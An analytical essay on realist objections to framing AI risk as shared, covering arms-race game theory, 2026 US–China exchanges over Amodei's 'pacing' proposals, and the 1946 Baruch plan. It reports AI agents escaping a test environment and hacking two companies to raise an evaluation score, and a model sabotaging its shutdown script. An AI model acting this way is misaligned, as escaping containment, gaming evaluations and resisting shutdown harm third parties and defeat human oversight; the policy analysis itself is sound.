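# Realist objections to framing AI risk as a shared human problem

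## The shared-risk framing and the three realist objections to it

The shared-risk framing presents advanced AI as a threat to all states alike, which they should meet with joint restraint. Its sharpest critics draw on realism, a family of international relations theories holding that states put their own security and power first because no authority stands above them. These critics object that states' interests diverge, that rivals will exploit the appeal to a common danger, and that the appeal ends in unilateral restraint, where one state accepts limits that its rival does not. American and Soviet diplomats had a version of this dispute in 1946 over the control of atomic energy, and a public call in September 2026 to slow AI development revived it.

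The headline of an MIT Technology Review article (2025) summarizes the shared-risk framing: there can be no winners in an AI arms race between the United States and China. The article urged the two governments to identify AI threats and reduce them jointly.

One way to defend that line is to speak for humanity as a whole. When some feared that the first atomic test might burn off the earth's atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take that chance. Realists can easily reply that few governments reason like this. They have more trouble with a version that appeals only to national survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which retells the Compton story, takes from the political scientist Nathan Sears the point that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humankind is a threat to every nation. But the paper adds that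 a government may accept all this and still hold that restraint exposes it to a more likely danger, a rival that does not restrain itself.

### Why realists expect competition

Kenneth Waltz gave modern realism its starting point, anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions, that states are the key actors in an anarchic system and that their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduces from these assumptions that states care greatly about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals.

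John Mearsheimer's own theory is harsher. The Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, a report on a discussion of Mearsheimer's book of the same name, lists its five assumptions: states dominate an anarchic system, all have some capacity to attack, none can be certain of another's long-term intentions, survival is their highest goal, and they calculate rationally. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* explains that, under this theory, no government can know what margin of power over its neighbours would be safe, or predict what a rival will be able to do in ten or twenty years. A great power therefore keeps seeking more power and regards only predominance as security.

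Joseph Grieco made the argument about relative gains, meaning what one state gains compared with its rival, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who accepted that anarchy impedes cooperation but thought institutions could overcome this obstacle. In their models, each state tries to gain as much as it can. Grieco replied that this misreads anarchy, because a state that must protect itself also considers who will gain more, since its partner may later turn a larger gain into power.

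Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how states that are all content with things as they are can still end up arming against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended to use it that way. Jervis added that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot guarantee that their successors will want it too.

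Fearon (1995) made that last point precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that because war causes losses on both sides, two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins it with probability *p*, and the war causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If *p* is 0.6 and each side's losses are 0.1, both states prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

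Anarchy by itself therefore does not explain why states fight. Fearon gives two main explanations. The first is that states hide or misrepresent their strength and resolve. The second is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. A rising power may offer a declining one generous terms for the future, but nothing can make the rising power honor them once it has risen. Fearon was explaining wars, and he granted that the security dilemma may well foster arms races.

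### Realists who favour arms control

These theories don't directly imply racing. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) treats power as a means and thinks states run risks when they have too much of it as well as too little, because great strength can push other states to arm and form alliances. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* divides realists by how much power they think states seek. Defensive realists think states seek power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists, led by Mearsheimer, think states keep going until they reach something like hegemony.

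For a defensive realist, arms control can be plain self-interest. If my arms frighten you into arming, a limit that binds us both may leave each of us safer than a lead that neither can keep. The realist Charles Glaser titled a 1994 article *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help*. Much of Jervis's article is about when states can reach such limits. The chances improve when mutual restraint is worth more, being cheated does less harm, cheating brings less gain, a collapse of cooperation does more harm, and each side has better grounds to expect the other to comply.

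Writing on AI is split in the same way. Henry Kissinger, for decades the best-known American practitioner of power politics, and Graham Allison argued in 2023 for a path to AI arms control. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, takes Kissinger as a model and draws on the Cold War to urge Washington and Beijing to move quickly to détente, built on AI arms control. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism outright and conclude that the United States and China should cooperate. So the claim that realism rules out a common limit on AI needs a further premise, usually about the particular rival or technology.

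### Two states that can control what they build

A simple game shows why states face pressure to race. Suppose two states can each either restrain their AI development or race, and suppose for now that each can control whatever it builds. Each cell below lists State A's payoff first and State B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
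| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If State B shows restraint, State A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

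A does better on average by racing, however much it trusts B. Let *q* be the probability that B restrains. A's expected payoff is 3*q* from restraint and 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 2 from racing. Racing is therefore worth 2 more at every value of *q*, even when A is certain that B will keep its word.

Jervis noted that the logic changes when the same players meet repeatedly without a known end, which can help states cooperate. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that, while a state that complies gets 3 every round. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the state values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. But much of the case for racing depends on whether the first state to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains a permanent advantage. If it does, there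 is no later round in which to punish it, and repetition no longer gives it a reason to comply.

The concern for relative gains that Grieco describes makes the problem worse. If each state counts only the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, mutual restraint and mutual racing both score 0, while racing alone scores +5 and restraining alone scores −5. Neither state then has any reason to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Few states probably care only about the gap, but the closer two rivals come to doing so, the less a shared benefit will influence them.

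Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for competition over superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself, but defects if it fears the other will. The older name comes from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis retells, in which the hunters all eat stag if everyone stays at their post, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

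Trust now matters a great deal. If a state puts the chance that its rival will restrain itself at *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth *q* + 1, so the state should restrain itself whenever *q* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification, the means by which parties check on each other, could work even if it were far from perfect. Relative gains also matter much less. A state would prefer to race against a restrained rival only if it weighed the rival's gains at more than 80 percent of its own.

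The argument depends on the numbers they chose. They rank racing alone below mutual restraint because they expect a race to bring war, an extreme concentration of power at home, or loss of control, in which the AI acts against its makers' wishes and the makers cannot correct it. A reader who rejects those dangers will go back to the numbers in the first table.

Governments do reason in something like these tables. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and favoured building. It left out the case in which neither did. But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner, 1983) argued that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict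 under anarchy, and that scholars needed better models of how states enforce agreements. The tables are used here only to show which number a given argument depends on.

### Who makes the case about AI

The best-known argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that those who had it would hold "complete dominance over those who don't". If so, no great power can tolerate coming second, however mild its rival's intentions look today. He argued that China may be able to compete, and that the United States and its allies should therefore build superintelligence first and use the lead to protect liberal democracy. Writers in this camp tend to regard a race as inevitable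 and cooperation as naive, and often defend speed as a way to gain extra time for safety work.

If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, the 5 in the first table stands for a very large gain and the 0 for something close to the end of national independence. Katzke and Futerman point out that this requires an abrupt leap in capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and a system that can defeat a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. Fearon doubts the second condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because nobody can test either in the real world and a defender can use decoys, randomise, or deliver its weapons by other routes. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that a government that expects to lose its deterrent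 may act on that expectation, whether or not it is correct.

Parts of the U.S. government soon took a position similar to Aschenbrenner's. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people can). In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

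Katzke and Futerman distinguish seeking a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence, and they describe the first as the dominant American view in 2024. China may not be racing to superintelligence either. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, attributes the story of a desperate contest for superintelligence to American technology leaders and their supporters in government.

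The realist case in its current form appears in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a July 2026 essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. The essay combines all three objections. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

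### The three objections as arguments

*Interests diverge.* Rival states will restrain themselves together only if a common interest outweighs their rivalry. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI is a means of shaping that order, so neither will accept a limit that actually constrains it, whatever dangers they share. Dodge and Hochberg call the two states' goals "fundamentally at odds" and point to Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. They quote the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who wrote early in the atomic age that science had joined all nations by bonds of common interest, and dismiss the idea as nonsense. They criticise the Trump administration almost as harshly for claiming in its 2026 defence strategy that a peace acceptable to both countries was possible.

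The premise that the two states want different things is well supported, but it does not follow that they cannot reach an agreement. In Fearon's model, two states with wholly opposed claims on the same prize still have a range of settlements that both prefer to a fight. The first objection is therefore strongest when combined with the other two, because divergent interests block an agreement only alongside something else, such as a commitment problem or a belief that racing alone is better than any deal.

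*Rivals exploit the appeal.* A government can easily endorse restraint if nobody can force it to comply. A state that trails its rival gains when the rival slows down, so it will praise common limits, sign them if it must, and carry on in secret. Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. A rival can also work on public opinion by encouraging activists in the other country who want restraint for their own reasons. Soviet officials called overt and covert operations of this kind "active measures".

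Dodge and Hochberg's two reasons amount to one. If both states obeyed a limit, the leader would stay ahead, so slowing its rival would help the follower catch up only if the follower also broke the rules or the rules favored it. Their argument therefore depends on the prediction that China will cheat, which can be checked against the record of past agreements. But they also write that China will take part only to the extent that its leaders see a comparative advantage in doing so. On that view, China's refusal would confirm that interests diverge, and its acceptance would confirm that it plans to exploit the agreement. Since the claim fits both outcomes, neither supports it, and the test has to be what China does after it has made a promise.

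*The result is unilateral restraint.* Courts and a free press hold some governments to their treaties, but a ruling party that stands above the law complies only when it wishes. A treaty between the two kinds of government therefore restrains only the first, which ends up with the worst payoff in the table, 0 against the other's 5. This argument requires only that the two political systems treat their own promises differently, not that the rival planned to deceive from the start. Dodge and Hochberg cite as precedents the Soviet record on arms control and German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish.

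In American politics, the same fear extends to purely domestic rules. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political committee supported by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says AI rules would let China gain superiority. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government review of new models. The stated reason was that the United States leads China and should let nothing get in the way of that lead. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2.

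How bad it is for a state to be cheated depends on how large a loss it can withstand. In Jervis's account of the hydrogen bomb debate in Washington, opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to protect the country even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive being cheated; otherwise it must move first. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI can produce a sudden and decisive advantage than if a cheated state would have time to catch up.

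Even if all three objections hold, they show only that an agreement would fail. Dodge and Hochberg also recommend denying chips, software and talent to China while the United States develops AI as quickly as possible. That recommendation needs a separate argument, because a state can give up on a treaty and still decide that a slower pace is in its interest.

### Evidence about states and assumptions about machines

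These arguments rest on different kinds of premises. Some are claims about how states have behaved, such as that the Soviet Union broke its agreements, that democracies let violations pass, or that China has kept or broken earlier promises. History can support or weaken these claims, depending on how closely the old case resembles the new one. Other premises depend on controllability, meaning whether the builders of an advanced AI system can make it do what they intend and stop it when they wish. One of these is the table's payoff of 5 for building the most powerful AI alone, which a state receives only if the system obeys. If the builder might lose control, that payoff falls, perhaps below the 3 for mutual restraint, and evidence of Soviet or Chinese cheating cannot show by how much.

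Even a perfectly obedient AI might not give its owner dominance. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply even if the AI stays under control, so a realist could be right about control and still overestimate the advantage the AI would bring.

We can ask whether each realist claim rests on how states have behaved or on an assumption that the builder stays in control. Dodge and Hochberg's essay makes both kinds of claim. Its account of treaty violations concerns past behaviour, which historians can check. Its call for speed, to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", assumes that faster development gives Washington more power that it can direct. An earlier part of the essay, which the two say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, describes a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down. The conclusion urges speed without discussing that result.

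## The September 2026 call to slow AI, and the replies from Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, the month Dodge and Hochberg published their essay against AI arms control, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the U.S. government for the means to slow AI down. Their request followed an incident at OpenAI, which disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this autonomously to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new levels of capability.

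The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI, the most capable models, more slowly than is possible, but without stopping. According to Nolan (2026), the statement asks for government help to build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

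The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI, but signing did not commit them to using it. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that pacing would require companies, and ultimately governments, to cooperate, and that it would be too late to start preparing once the need arose.

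### Amodei's essay of September 12

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI down immediately. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces that month's argument to September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Amodei's essay followed on September 12.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI. First, AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the July incident persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, no better at following its makers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to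 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about these failures. He now wrote that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

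Amodei's competitors backed him within hours. In the Axios timeline that Mok reproduces, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mok, who thought the messages looked almost coordinated, pointed to the financial and political interests behind them.

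Even if they were all sincere, their agreement applies only to the rivalry between American companies. Each had reason to fear slowing down alone, and a rule for all of them would remove that fear, but it would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

### A shared danger and a Chinese threat

Amodei appealed to a common danger and ended by saying "we owe it to humanity to try", a line Elliot Leavy later quoted against him. He also wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, which he called the autocracy with "by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

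But Amodei treated China as a threat in the same essay. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad.

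The call for a slowdown was new, but Amodei had held this second view for some time. In January, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and named chips as the most important ingredient.

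*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thought developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. By that rule, American companies can do the safety work they need on their own if it delays them by no more than their lead. If the delay would be longer, either China must slow down too or Washington must lengthen the lead, which chip controls are meant to do.

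So the essay is consistent as an American strategy, and it already concedes much of what realists ask for. Amodei accepted the objection to unilateral restraint and capped the slowdown accordingly. But under his plan the time for American safety work comes partly from holding China back, so Chinese officials were unlikely to read it as a neutral proposal about a shared danger.

Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, sees a contradiction in how Amodei treats control. He says Amodei describes AI in general as something that may escape its makers' control, but Chinese AI as an obedient instrument of the state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, however, Amodei allowed for both outcomes in China. He wrote that the Chinese projects would run the "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks,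 they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The assumption about the American side is weaker. Amodei's main evidence of danger was an American company's loss of control over its own agents, and he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies are not reliably preventing such failures, an American lead does not remove the danger, and the case for protecting that lead has to rest on the argument about drones. Bauschard has a good reply to that argument, which is that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, so a better model alone does not determine which country would dominate the other.

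### Trump's reply and the charge that slowing helps China

President Trump answered the next day. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". ABC News reported his remarks and added that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were expected to discuss AI governance eleven days later.

In his remark, Trump described the payoff of 5 for racing alone in its simplest form. That payoff rests on two assumptions, lasting advantage and control. Trump's reason was that America was ahead, which supports neither assumption.

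Leavy (2026) made the fuller argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a September 16 article in the British magazine UnHerd. Leavy thought Trump's instinct was right and described two ways to win. A country can supply the open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify) that everyone else builds on, or it can reach superintelligence first. Leavy said Amodei's plan threatened both.

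Amodei wanted inspectors inside laboratories, tests before release, and an owner able to withdraw a model if something went wrong. No company can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it. Leavy concluded that the plan would hold back American open-weight models in a market China already led, citing three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese family of models. In this view, developing countries that build on Chinese models give Beijing great leverage.

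Downloads are evidence of adoption but weaker evidence of power, because a user who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its maker later wants. Leverage would have to come through updates, technical standards or related services. This part of the argument also doesn't bear on pacing itself, because a government could slow the most capable systems and leave weaker open models alone.

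Leavy's claim about superintelligence depends on the same assumption about control as Trump's. Amodei's cap also challenges the claim. A slowdown no longer than the American lead would narrow or erase that lead, but China would pull ahead only if someone had measured the lead wrongly or China sped up in the meantime. Both are real risks, and their size depends on [how far ahead the United States is](#what-a-slowdown-would-cost-the-united-states-in-its-lead-over-china).

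### How Beijing replied

The first Chinese response came on Sunday, September 13, in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Its editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a Cold War playbook for AI. When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance.

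The commerce ministry was harsher. It called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The Global Times also quoted three Chinese researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, made the objection most directly, saying that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while calling for limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Because a state newspaper chose these quotes, they are evidence of the argument Beijing wanted to make, not of what Chinese specialists in general believe.

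A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ABC News. The developers were said to be using distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless and said that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. This dispute probably caused some of the anger at Amodei.

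Nobody with authority had offered China a limit on AI, so none of these officials had refused one. Amodei does not speak for the U.S. government, and Trump had just dismissed the idea of slowing down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put Beijing's question this way: if Washington wants help with frontier AI safety while restricting China's access to the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

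### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents held summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, then met more briefly in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The May summit led to a joint Board of Trade. Ng credits the May and September summits together with an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks, though the specific measure dates from September.

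The Washington talks went ahead as planned, after PBS News' *Trump and Xi Jinping will hold talks in Washington* (2026) had announced them for Thursday, September 24. Xi returned to Beijing that Saturday. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a three-day summit with no major breakthroughs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts valued the summit's working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating.

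Trump and Xi also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House meant the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the agreement does not signal a shared view about systems far beyond human ability. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

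An incident channel lets one government warn the other about an accident or explain that an attack was not deliberate, without limiting what either of them builds. Neither state gains much by breaking such an agreement, so the commitment problem hardly arises. The channel shows that two rivals with opposed aims can cooperate on a shared danger, even during a dispute over chips. It is much less clear whether they could agree on a limit that required them to give something up.

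Three days after Xi left, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Washington had no slowdown policy that it could have asked Beijing to match.

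The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 showed the same difference. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". On the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said publicly that the United States opposed global regulation of the technology. Realists would answer that China gave up nothing by endorsing coordination, and the statement included no specific limit that anyone could hold China to.

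### The November sequel and its critics

Amodei (2026) turned mostly to American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

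China was less prominent in this essay. Amodei applauded the incident channel and restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against competitors. Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry about the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing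 to go public. Xiao Qian's remark about Chinese competitors comes from the same suspicion.

Regulatory capture is a plausible motive, and parts of the plan would suit a company in Anthropic's position, since a rich developer can afford audits that a new one cannot. But the waiting period would restrict whoever has the strongest model most, which makes it an odd choice for a leader that only wants to stay ahead. Even if the capture charge is entirely correct, it concerns who gains inside the United States and doesn't settle whether a slower pace would reduce the danger or help China.

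The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticized the plan from the opposite side. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied on December 1 that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, although he had not said so explicitly. The group argued that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

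In the group's model, the proposed measures would delay advanced AI by only weeks or months. If the United States adopted the 60-to-90-day wait in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, AI able to match the best human AI researchers would arrive about 2 months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development.

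Amodei and Lifland disagree about *N*, the delay that safety requires. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group doubts that a year or two is enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Both positions rest on judgements about controllability, not on the behaviour of states, and those judgements determine whether China's cooperation is useful or indispensable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

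Lifland's group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down.

### Two readings of Beijing's reply

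A realist can take the Chinese reaction in September as confirmation that interests diverge, because Beijing talked about hegemony and containment when it had a chance to discuss a common danger. On another reading, Beijing was responding to the chip controls and would have answered differently if the proposal had left them out. These readings could both be partly true, since Washington restricts chips because it sees China as a rival. Policymakers need to know whether a change in American conduct could change China's answer.

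The events so far fit either reading. Chinese officials did complain about containment, as expected under the second reading, but a government that never meant to accept limits could also have used the chip controls as an excuse. China's agreement to the incident channel doesn't settle the question either, because China gave up so little by agreeing. The agreement does rule out an extreme version of each reading, since Beijing accepted some cooperation on AI risk despite its conflict with Washington and without requiring an end to the chip controls.

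A grievance about chip controls also gives China less reason to refuse a limit than it may seem. Suppose the controls lower China's payoff by *c* whether it restrains or races. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, China's payoffs become 5 − *c*, 3 − *c*, 2 − *c* and −*c*, and the differences between restraining and racing stay the same. To change China's choice, the controls must do more than impose this fixed loss.

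*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of an earlier Amodei essay, objects that Amodei ignored the security dilemma and made an arms race more likely by stressing hostility toward China. Such rhetoric might destroy trust, and that loss could decide the outcome in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma. An American pause of the kind Lifland's group proposes would help show which dilemma the two countries face. If China also slowed down, or opened its data centres to inspection, that would show that distrust had been the obstacle. If China used the pause to catch up, that would be strong evidence for the realists, and the United States would have lost part of its lead.

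The controls might also make an agreement less valuable to China by keeping China in second place. If both states slowed equally from where they stand now, China would be formally agreeing to let the United States keep its lead. If China valued this outcome at 1, below the 2 it gets when both race, it would refuse even if it trusted Washington completely. Its negotiating position would show this preference, because it would reject equal slowing but might accept a fixed ceiling on capability that both countries could reach.

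Or Beijing may be holding back cooperation to bargain for chips. In that case it should say what it wants in return. Washington could offer to relax the controls in stages, each after inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to a limit. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would take the chips and obstruct the inspectors. If China let the inspectors work and kept to the limit as the controls were lifted, that would show the controls had been a large part of the problem. If it refused every verified limit even with the chips on offer and the United States bound by the same terms, the claim that the two countries' interests diverge would have much better support than an angry editorial provides.

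The administration eased the chip ban in January 2026 without asking for any limit on AI in return, so the easing was not a test of this kind.

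## The failed plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy

A state that leads in a dangerous technology can offer to give up its lead in stages, moving to the next stage only after inspectors confirm that its rivals are complying. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, made such an offer in June 1946 at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 states that the General Assembly had created that January with Soviet agreement.

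Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States, described atomic weapons as a shared risk in almost the same terms now used for AI. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction, and that salvation "must be worked out by all for all". His plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a U.S. Department of Energy history. Realists can cite its failure as evidence that a common danger does not create common interests.

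### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led its five consultants. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

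The consultants thought inspection alone could not work. Most steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors in a national plant would have to guess its owner's intentions. If the Authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be a clear sign of cheating. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

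In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) explains that the consultants saw the system mainly as a way to give warning. One of them imagined the ruler of a fictional Ruritania seizing a plant. He would need about a year to make a bomb, and in that time the other members could go to war and bomb the plant. The consultants' report proposed no punishments and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

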